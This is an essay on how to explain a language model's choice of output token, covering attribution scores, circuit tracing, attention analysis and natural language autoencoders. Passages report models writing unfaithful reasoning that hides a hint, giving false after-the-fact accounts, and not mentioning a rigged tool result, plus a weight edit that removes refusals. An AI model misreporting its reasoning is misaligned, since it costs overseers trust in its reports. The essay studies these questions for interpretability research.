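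The more convincing reply is to run the edited prompt. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what we can infer from a set of scores, but the doctor inferred nothing from them. She changed one word and read the new output. She can't try every change, however, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 50 million single-token replacements and far more combinations. Attribution is useful for choosing which changes to try first, but its scores should count as an explanation only after somebody has tried those changes.

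### What matters and how it matters

Even a well-tested difference in the prompt doesn't explain how the model got from the prompt to the token. We know that the word "irregular" changed the output from "benign" to "malignant", but we don't know whether the model used something like medical knowledge or just a tendency to follow "irregular" with bad news.

Lipton gives defenders of the view a good answer to part of this. An explanation can be sound even if it is itself unexplained. The same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon spins once in the time it takes to orbit the earth. That explains what we see, even if we have no idea why the two periods are equal. If every explanation needed its own explanation, nobody could explain anything. Lipton also suggests that explaining why something happened may require a cause that made the difference, while explaining how it happened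 may not. By that standard, the doctor has answered her question about this report.

But she may want to know more than that. If the model favours "malignant" whenever it sees "irregular", whatever the word describes, it could go wrong on a report that mentions an irregular heartbeat and a harmless lump. She can test more reports, but two models can agree on every prompt she has tried and differ on one she hasn't. She needs to know the rule that the model follows, and to have a reason to expect it to hold. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Lipton says that we explain an event by giving its cause, but that we explain a causal regularity, such as the fact that smoking causes cancer, by giving the mechanism that connects the two. The tendency of "irregular" to favour "malignant" in this model is a regularity, so on Lipton's own account we explain it by giving the mechanism inside the model, rather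 than a difference in the input.

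## The view that the answer is a sequence of steps inside the model

The doctor's model could get from "irregular" to "malignant" in at least two ways. It might combine "irregular" with "margin" into something like "suspicious growth", which then makes "malignant" more likely. Or "irregular" might make bad news more likely, whatever it describes.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computation inside trained networks, want an explanation that tells these routes apart. It should name the intermediate steps between the prompt and the logits, and its predictions should hold when researchers intervene on those steps. If the model went through "suspicious growth", suppressing that step should make "malignant" lose its lead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages: splitting the model into parts, describing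 each part, working out how the parts affect each other, and checking the result by intervention. Anthropic published the method in March 2025, and several later methods extend it or try to do without parts of it.

### The same output by different steps

Suppose two programs take the name of a city and return the capital of its state. One has a table with "Austin" next to "Dallas". The other first finds the state, "Texas", and then looks up its capital. We can't tell them apart by asking about cities that both of them cover. But if we changed "Texas" to "California" while the two-step program was running, it would return "Sacramento", whereas the table program has no intermediate step to change.

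An explanation can match a model's outputs without matching its internal steps. Ameisen and colleagues call a match between the steps "mechanistic faithfulness", which is what "faithfulness" means here. They test for it by making the same change inside the model and inside their description of it, then comparing the effects.

### A readable copy of the model

Neurons, the individual units in the small network that each layer applies at each position, are the obvious candidates for steps but are hard to interpret. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the small networks using more readable units called features. They leave the attention steps unchanged.

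A feature reads the model's state at one layer and measures how well it matches a learned direction, e(i). If the result is above a threshold, it becomes the feature's activity, a(i). Otherwise the activity is 0. The feature then contributes to the reconstructed output of its own layer and every later one:

a(i) = e(i) · x if that exceeds the threshold, and 0 otherwise

reconstruction at layer L = the sum of a(i) × d(i, L) over all features i at layer L or earlier

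where x is the model's state and d(i, L) is the vector that feature i writes at layer L. Training penalises both the gap between the reconstruction and the original output, and the total amount of feature activity. Because of the second penalty, most features are silent on any given token, which makes it easier to find out what each one responds to. A researcher names a feature by looking at the passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes.

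The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and an error of about 21.7%.

Letting a feature write to many layers makes explanations shorter. On an analogy prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, transcoders that each covered a single layer produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed this path into features at the first layer. But it hid a loop, visible in the single-layer version, in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthened one another. If the original model has this loop, the shorter explanation is unfaithful to the model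 in leaving it out.

The replacement model uses the transcoder's reconstructions in place of the small networks' outputs. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had kept only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. This excluded easy tokens, on which the two models would presumably agree more often, so the match rate on ordinary text is presumably higher. Even so, 50% is low for a model meant to stand in for another.

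The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, they add the difference back as a constant, called an error term. They also freeze the attention weights, and the scale factors that normalise the model's states, at their values in the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same logits as the original model on that prompt.

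The corrections guarantee that match, so it isn't evidence that the steps are right. Suppose the transcoder produces 3.1 where the original produced 3.4. Adding 0.3 corrects the number on this prompt, whatever caused the error. If we then change something upstream, the original's 3.4 might become 1 while the corrected copy's value stays near 3.4, a difference that only an intervention would reveal.

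### Edges and the acronym example

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another. For an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t, the formula is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s → t) is the amount that one unit of this activity adds to the target's input. To find w, we take the vectors that s writes at each layer before t, carry them forward through the frozen attention and scaling, and measure how far they point in the direction that t reads:

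w(s → t) = the sum over layers L of d(s, L) · J(L) · e(t)

where J(L) is the matrix that carries a vector from layer L to the target's layer. Because everything between the two features is frozen or linear, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input.

The edges describe a run exactly, but like the contributions to "blue" and "purple", they don't always give the size of the effect of a change. One reason is the target's threshold. Suppose a source with activity 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2 to a target, another source contributes −0.5, and the target's threshold is 1. The target's input is 1.5, which is above the threshold, so its activity is 1.5. If we remove the first source, the input becomes −0.5 and the target's activity falls to 0, a drop of 1.5 rather than 2.

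Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented name, using the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position. These lead to features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym and having already written the N.

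The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features, as the graph predicts. Suppressing "say _A" had little effect on the output until the researchers made the intervention five times stronger. They attribute the small initial effect partly to the group containing only one feature.

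We can use the same kind of graph to compare two tokens by subtracting the edges into one logit from the edges into the other. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. Another runs from "Michael Jordan" through basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". When we compare these two tokens, the path from "plays" and "sport" should mostly cancel, much as "from" did when Yin and Neubig compared "barking" with "crying", and the path from "Michael Jordan" should remain.

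### What pruning removes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute values of the weights on the edges entering each node and scale them to sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edges' scaled weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. They then keep the most influential nodes up to a cutoff, and prune the edges in a similar way.

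With the default settings, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The measure behind that 20% is a "completeness score", the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens in the graph rather than from error terms or nodes that pruning removed. For another acronym prompt, the trade-off went as follows:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
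|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

These scores describe the graph. Nobody ran the original model with only the 55 surviving nodes, so a completeness of 0.70 doesn't mean those nodes alone would produce 70% of the original logit. Because the scores use absolute values, a node can also count as influential because it worked against the target. That is reasonable for finding every step that mattered, but it makes the score a poor measure of what favoured one token over another.

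The diagrams in the published papers are even smaller than the pruned graphs. Researchers make them by selecting nodes by hand and merging features with similar roles into groups called supernodes, which takes a lot of time and judgement. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem" when the prompt is a sum.

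### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might do this in two steps, by way of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both a path through "Texas" features and direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. On the first path, "Dallas" features activate a group of "Texas" features. Separately, features for "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the name of some capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both raise the logit of "Austin", directly and through "say Austin" features. The "Texas" group is less uniform than its label suggests, since one of its features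 responds to law and government in Texas, which hardly matters for this prompt.

After labelling and grouping the features, the researchers suppressed one group at a time in Haiku itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" nearly unchanged, and Haiku produced the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku produced words that weren't capitals.

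The step we should cite depends on the alternative token. The "Texas" step explains why Haiku emitted "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", since both are capitals. The "say a capital" step explains why it emitted "Austin" rather than a word that isn't a capital. Lipton's difference condition applies to steps inside the model much as it does to prompts.

In one test, the researchers ran a second prompt that asked about the state containing Oakland, and found a matching graph with "California" features where the first had "Texas" features. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

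This is good evidence for the two-step route. Haiku must be able to combine a representation of a state with the request for a capital, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce "Sacramento". In Woodward's terms, the state representation is a cause of the answer. The swap is also more informative than suppression alone, because it produced a specific new answer that the researchers could predict, while damaging almost any important part of a network can stop it from answering correctly.

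The swap doesn't measure how much the two-step route contributed in the original run. Suppose the two-step route gave "Austin" a lead of 3 over "Sacramento" and the shortcut added another 4. Replacing Texas with an equally strong California would change the 3 to −3, so "Austin" would still lead by 1. Injecting California at double strength would change it to −6, and "Sacramento" would win by 2. So the swap can change the answer to "Sacramento" even when the shortcut contributed more than half of the original lead.

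The interventions are often unnaturally strong. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often have to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change an output, and that the features they inject are often much more active than usual. They suspect that they have to overcompensate because their features capture only part of each mechanism. In the Dallas experiments, replacing Texas with something other than a US state required larger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those replacements fit less naturally into the circuit.

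A single prompt also does not show how Haiku answers questions about capitals in general. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, and a different mechanism might pass the same tests.

### Steps that begin before the token

Some of the steps that produce a token happen while the model is processing earlier text. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there could make it write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". When the researchers suppressed the features for both words and injected "green", the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break.

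An attribution score that credited "rabbit" to the earlier words of the second line would miss this planning. Those words do make "rabbit" likely, but the "rabbit" features had helped to select them. Nguyen's warning about self-attribution is about this kind of case. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They can't tell whether Haiku didn't plan in the other poems or the transcoder missed the features.

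### How well the graphs predict interventions

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify, and it depends on their judgement and their choice of prompts. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the diagrams cover a small fraction of what the model does.

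The quantitative tests have mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph for each of 20 prompts and measured how the downstream features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, so the graphs are a decent guide to which features affect which others.

They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Agreement fell with each further layer, especially on the size of the effects. A graph is therefore more reliable for a step's immediate effects than for its effect on a distant output, but explaining a token usually requires the distant effects.

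Some of the agreement is also automatic. Suppose that in a graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of a token. With attention frozen, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the edge and the experiment use the same fixed weights. The effects on C and the token are the informative results. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat the effect on the model's output as the most important check.

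Addition is an example where this kind of explanation partly succeeds. Haiku answers "36+59=" correctly, and its graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the total. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, which is consistent with the explanation, since 9 + 9 ends in 8 and the path for size was intact. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 changed the answer to 91, although the same logic (6 + 6) predicts 92. Both results support the separation into paths, but only the first supports the more detailed account of how the model handles the digits.

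Other failures come from what the graph leaves out. When a user disguised a request for malware with erratic capital letters, Haiku refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms. These have no incoming edges, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal began. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although these can be important. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless other features, such as those for a familiar name, suppress them. To explain why Haiku answered a question rather than declining, we need to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented Michael Batkin, so their search for internal steps relied on a difference in the input.

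### Why information moved

In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show. Freezing the attention weights lets us trace the information that moved between positions, but it doesn't explain why that information moved.

Sometimes all we want to know is why the model used information from one part of the prompt rather than another. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the new one, which means only that the model emitted "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B beside 1945. It doesn't show why the information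 came from that option rather than from 1776 or 1865.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published Anthropic's extension in July 2025. An attention layer contains many units called heads, each of which computes its own weights. A head gives each earlier position a score that depends on the states at that position and the current one. Both states are approximately sums of features, so we can multiply out the score:

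score = the sum over pairs (i, j) of a(i) × b(j) × [f(i) · W · g(j)] + terms for biases and errors

where a(i) and f(i) are the activities and directions of the features at the current position, b(j) and g(j) are those at the earlier position, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. The method also calculates how much each head contributed to an edge in the graph, so a researcher knows which heads to examine.

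For the second "Aunt", the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by moving information to it from the first "Aunt", the word before it. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from only the calculation of the important heads' attention scores, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending. A component may therefore have been important in the original run even if suppressing it has little effect.

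In the multiple-choice case, the heads scored positions highly if "correct answer" features were active there. They always tended to do this somewhat, and more strongly when the prompt called for a choice between options. The researchers confirmed this by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to the other options. This doesn't explain how the model computed that 1945 was correct, but it replaces an uninformative edge with a step that we can investigate.

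The extension has drawbacks. To keep the number of routes through the heads manageable, Kamath and colleagues describe the state at every layer with features instead of transcoders. As a result, attributions through the small networks are no longer linear and may be more specific to the prompt. Their method also explains scores better than it explains weights. A softmax turns the scores for all earlier positions into weights, just as it turns logits into probabilities, so a position gets a large weight only if its score is high compared with the others. Why the head attended to 1945 rather than 1776 is therefore another contrastive question, and a researcher still has to search by hand for whatever lowered the score of 1776.

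Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, handle this competition directly with a method called ACC++. It improves on a method that Franco and Crovella (2025) introduced in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. ACC++ needs no replacement model and only a single run of the original. It works backwards from the components that directly affect the chosen logit:

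1. For a head that attends to some position, it splits the head's matrix into separate channels, each of which responds to one direction in the current state and one in the earlier state.
2. It treats every combination of an earlier component and a channel as a candidate signal, and ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight using Integrated Gradients.
3. It removes the top candidates one by one, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.
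4. It repeats the procedure for the heads that sent those signals.

The resulting graphs are much smaller than those from the earlier method. On the indirect-object task, in which a model chooses between two people's names, the average graph for Google's Gemma-2 2B shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges. For GPT-2 Small, the number of nodes fell from 205 to 85.

Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal in a phrase. They counted a signal as interpretable if a language model judge accepted the description more often for text where the signal was strong than for random text. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test only separates meaningful descriptions from noise, so an imprecise description can pass. Gemma-2 2B is by far the largest of the three models, so its low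 score is discouraging for using the method on larger models.

The removals in ACC++ test whether a signal caused a head to attend to a position, not whether it changed the output token. The researchers also ablated some of the signals and often found a measurable effect on performance in the indirect-object task, which is some evidence that these signals affect the output. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, also from 2026, uses a different technique to split attention scores into interpretable parts.

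### Ranking components without a replacement model

Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor. Each other model needs its own transcoder. Anyone who uses a transcoder also has to show that the replacement model works like the original. If we could find the important steps in the original model, we would avoid both problems.

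*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a ranking of a model's components by intervening on many of them at once. The training uses pairs of prompts with different correct answers. At each step, the program picks a random number k, mostly preserves the k highest-scoring components, and moves the others towards their values on the second prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the preserved components do more to keep the first prompt's answer ahead of the second's. The final ranking gives nested sets, like Russian dolls, because the top 10 components always include the top 5.

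The September 2026 paper reports first place on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. However, the score measures something narrower than faithfulness to the model's steps. It is the logit difference that remains when only the top-ranked components are intact, divided by the full model's difference (after subtracting a baseline from both) and averaged over component sets of different sizes. A method that exactly preserved the full model's logit difference at every size would score about 1.

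A score of 5.6 therefore means the selected components produce a much larger logit difference than the whole model does. In the colour example, contributions of +3, −1.5 and +0.5 gave "blue" a lead of 2. If we keep the two positive contributions and set the other to 0, the lead is 3.5 and the score is 1.75, even though we have left out a component that affected the odds. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit. They also report strong results on a second measure, which checks only whether the target stays ahead of the alternative and gives more weight to small sets.

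Matryoshka attribution addresses one objection to attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues responded to their own impossibility theorem by suggesting optimising directly for the task of interest, and Matryoshka attribution does this by learning its ranking from the effects of interventions. But the ranking only shows which components support the target, not what any of them represents.

It can also rank changes to the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that Meta made by further training a base model, the researchers restored 1% of the weights to their values before that training. This removed the model's refusals while preserving its other abilities. To explain why the model refuses a request rather than complying, we could therefore cite a small part of what it learned in its later training.

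### Automating the labels

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the part of circuit tracing that people usually do by hand. It traces the original model's neurons rather than the features of a trained replacement, although it simplifies how it calculates gradients to make the attributions linear. For each neuron, it records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to the logits of the leading candidates. It then groups neurons with similar records and uses language models to label each group.

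They repeated the Dallas case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. One group of neurons, which the system had labelled "Dallas Texas", seemed to play the same role as the "Texas" features in Haiku. Setting these neurons to zero cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. "Oklahoma" had at most 3.5% before, so the logit difference between the two tokens fell from at least 3.3 to about 0.9. "Austin" was still the most likely answer without the group, so other neurons must also have made it more likely.

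When the researchers set another group of neurons, labelled "capital city first token", to zero, "Texas" became the top answer at 93.4%. This agrees well with the two-step account, since a model that had found the state but lost the request for its capital might well name the state. The result is also more convincing than another success on Haiku would be, because the researchers used a different model and different units, and set the neurons to zero instead of pushing them to negative values.

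The same system helped explain a failure of safety training. In one prompt, an impatient user complains of "ridiculous" advice and has five pills left over. The model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. By the researchers' measure, 28% of its replies were harmful. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that responded to "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activity of a group that responded to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. The interventions also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21% and 13%, respectively.

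Arora and colleagues scored the labels by measuring how well another language model could predict each group's records from its label. For eight groups that people had already identified in the Dallas circuit, the model predicted which input tokens mattered about equally well from an expert's labels and from the system's, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. It predicted the effects on output tokens better from the system's labels (0.81) than from the expert's (0.65). The system had an advantage because it could keep the best of 20 attempts, as judged by the same scoring method.

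Arora and colleagues argue that even a complete account of a model's internal steps would need to be translated into human language, and they expect language models to do the translating. They also point to work that trains a language model to turn internal states directly into words, without building a graph first.

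## The view that the answer should be a statement in plain words

On this view, an explanation of a token must be stated in words that the person who asked can follow. Suppose the doctor asks why the model emitted "benign" rather than "malignant", and a researcher traces the case and gives her an attribution graph with 55 nodes, including features for "smooth", "margin" and "harmless growth". She still has to work out the answer from the graph, when she wanted something like "the report describes the margin as smooth, which usually means the lump is harmless".

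Besides being convenient, a statement in plain words can express how pieces of evidence relate. A list of active features has no grammar, so we can't tell from "smooth", "margin" and "harmless growth" whether the model took the smooth margin as evidence of a harmless growth or favoured "benign" in spite of it. A graph adds arrows and signs, which helps, but it still has no simple way to express "this would matter less if the patient were older". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods can only describe a state as a weighted sum of items from a fixed vocabulary, which can have unpredictable gaps.

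A language model can write a fluent explanation whether or not it is true. In this section, an explanation is faithful if it names the factors that an intervention would show affected the model's choice of token. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers or explain its answer afterwards when a user asks, or a second model can describe the first model's internal states in English.

### Reasoning written before the answer

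Many models now write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. If the doctor's model writes "The margin is smooth, so the lump is probably harmless" and then emits "benign", that sentence is part of the input the model uses to compute the logit for "benign". The sentence can therefore help cause the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot. To test whether it does, we can change "smooth" to "irregular" in the reasoning, leave the scan report unchanged, and measure how much the logit difference between "benign" and "malignant" falls.

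Reasoning can pass this test and still leave out the main cause of the answer. Suppose the prompt included the remark "my professor thinks it's benign", and the model wrote about the margin only because of that remark. Editing the sentence about the margin might well change the answer, but the reader wouldn't learn that the remark had influenced it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions, picked out the cases where a hint had changed the answer, and found that the written reasoning often didn't mention the hint.

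Experiments of this kind show how a model behaves over many questions, but the doctor is looking at a single piece of reasoning. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, score each chain of thought individually. They choose a few informative tokens in every sentence and trace a small circuit for them. They use these circuits to build a graph of how the sentences relate, and build a second graph from the model's internal states while it processes the same sentences. The score is the distance between the two graphs, and a large distance suggests unfaithful reasoning.

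The method did better than its competitors on four datasets. But the labels in those datasets come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, since nobody has a record of the true internal process. The method also doesn't check the content of a sentence against the circuit, because both graphs come from the model's internals. A high score could give the doctor reason to distrust a paragraph, but it wouldn't lead her to the professor.

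### Accounts given afterwards

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it answered that it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The attribution graph for that sum contained parallel paths for the last digit and the size of the total, but no such sequence of steps.

Haiku's account is a correct way to reach 95, and the one that schools teach. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model acquired the two abilities separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, while training shaped its method of adding in whatever way produced right answers. Nothing in that process compared the explanation with the method. (The evidence against carrying is the separate path for size. The experiment in which Haiku's answer changed to 98 doesn't count against it, because carrying would also give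 98 for 39 + 59.)

When a language model is asked to explain an answer it has already given, it writes the explanation in a new run, which takes in the question, the answer and the request to explain. The new run could use whatever produced the answer, or it could work out a likely story from the answer alone. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, set up a case in which the cause of the answer was known. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%.

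The expert's opinion meets Lipton's difference condition for explaining why these models so often chose the wrong option rather than the right one. Yet when the prompt continued with "Why did you choose" that option, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. Anyone who relied on the explanations would have missed the largest known influence on the answers. These are small models, and larger ones may do better, but the experiment shows that a sensible-sounding reason is, by itself, weak evidence of why a model chose its answer.

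### Training a model to explain itself

If models give poor accounts because nobody trained them to give accurate ones, we could train them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with three kinds of question:

- What kinds of input activate this feature?
- How would the output change if we replaced this internal state with one from another prompt?
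- How would the answer change if we removed this part of the prompt?

They first obtained the answers by experiment or from existing interpretability methods, then trained models to produce them. For the first kind of question, the model receives the feature's direction as if it were a word in the prompt. The table shows how well different models described the insides of Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of scores measures agreement with reference descriptions of features. The other two show the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the activity predicted from the descriptions and the measured activity.

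| Model giving the description | Features | Whole internal states | Differences between two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
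| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

Training helps, and the model explains itself better than a much larger relative explains it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself more accurately than other models can. But the model's predecessor explains it just as well, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internal states rather than from self-observation. Li and colleagues also find that the more similar two models are, the better one explains the other.

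The doctor is asking the third kind of question. If a model could answer it reliably, she could learn that removing "smooth margin" would have changed "benign" to "malignant". Li and colleagues report that models had an advantage in explaining themselves here too. She would still do better to run the edited prompt, which takes one more call and gives her the actual answer. Predictions would be more useful for a long prompt with thousands of possible edits, where they could help her choose which to try.

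A trained explainer might also just reproduce its training data. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some evidence against this. The training explanations stayed fixed while the model's behaviour shifted, yet the model's own explanations followed the new behaviour, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised its training data.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Li and colleagues needed a supply of correct answers for training, but nobody has a list of correct English descriptions for whole internal states. Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, get round this by testing whether a second model can rebuild the state from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. It works as follows:

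1. The researchers run the target model on a text and record its internal state at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives this state in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. A second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces a list of numbers, its guess at the original state.
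4. The verbalizer receives a higher reward the closer the guess is to the original, and the reconstructor learns from its error.

If h is the original state and r is the reconstruction, the reward is essentially −|h − r|², and researchers report the result as

variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − r|²) / (average of |h − m|²)

where m is the average state. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text loses a good deal of the state.

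The reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. During the later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries.

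### What the case studies support

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the rabbit with Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA's text for the end of the first line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this was connected to the couplet's ending, they edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into states, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own state at the line break.

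About half the time, the line ended as intended. When the difference added to the state was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the state with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 still wrote its usual ending. But the replacement worked on Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

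This is decent evidence that the state at the line break affects the rhyme and that the NLA's text captured something relevant to it. It doesn't support the rest of the text, which included a supposed quote of an earlier line that wasn't in the prompt. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the push might have made that word more likely without changing any plan.

Another experiment partly answers this last worry. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, and the resulting push made odd numbers much more common, although the edit didn't add the word "odd" or any number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the text had captured the model's belief about what would be rewarded. In *Natural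 Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) prefer a weaker reading: the push carries the content of the edit and works much like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The state would then affect the choice of number, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, rather than a belief.

In a third case, the question was why Opus 4.6 emitted "491" rather than "492". The user had asked it to do a sum with a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then reused that result. The researchers tested this explanation with an attribution graph, which supported it. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91"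 outweighed one for "ends in 92".

NLAs can also point to causes in training. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message, and the NLA's text mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The researchers therefore searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

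### Identifying a state without describing it

An NLA's description can identify a state without explaining anything, just as Lipton's "event on page 17" picked out a cause without explaining anything. As Šekrst and Geld argue, a successful reconstruction shows that the text contained enough information to identify the state, not that its claims about the state are true.

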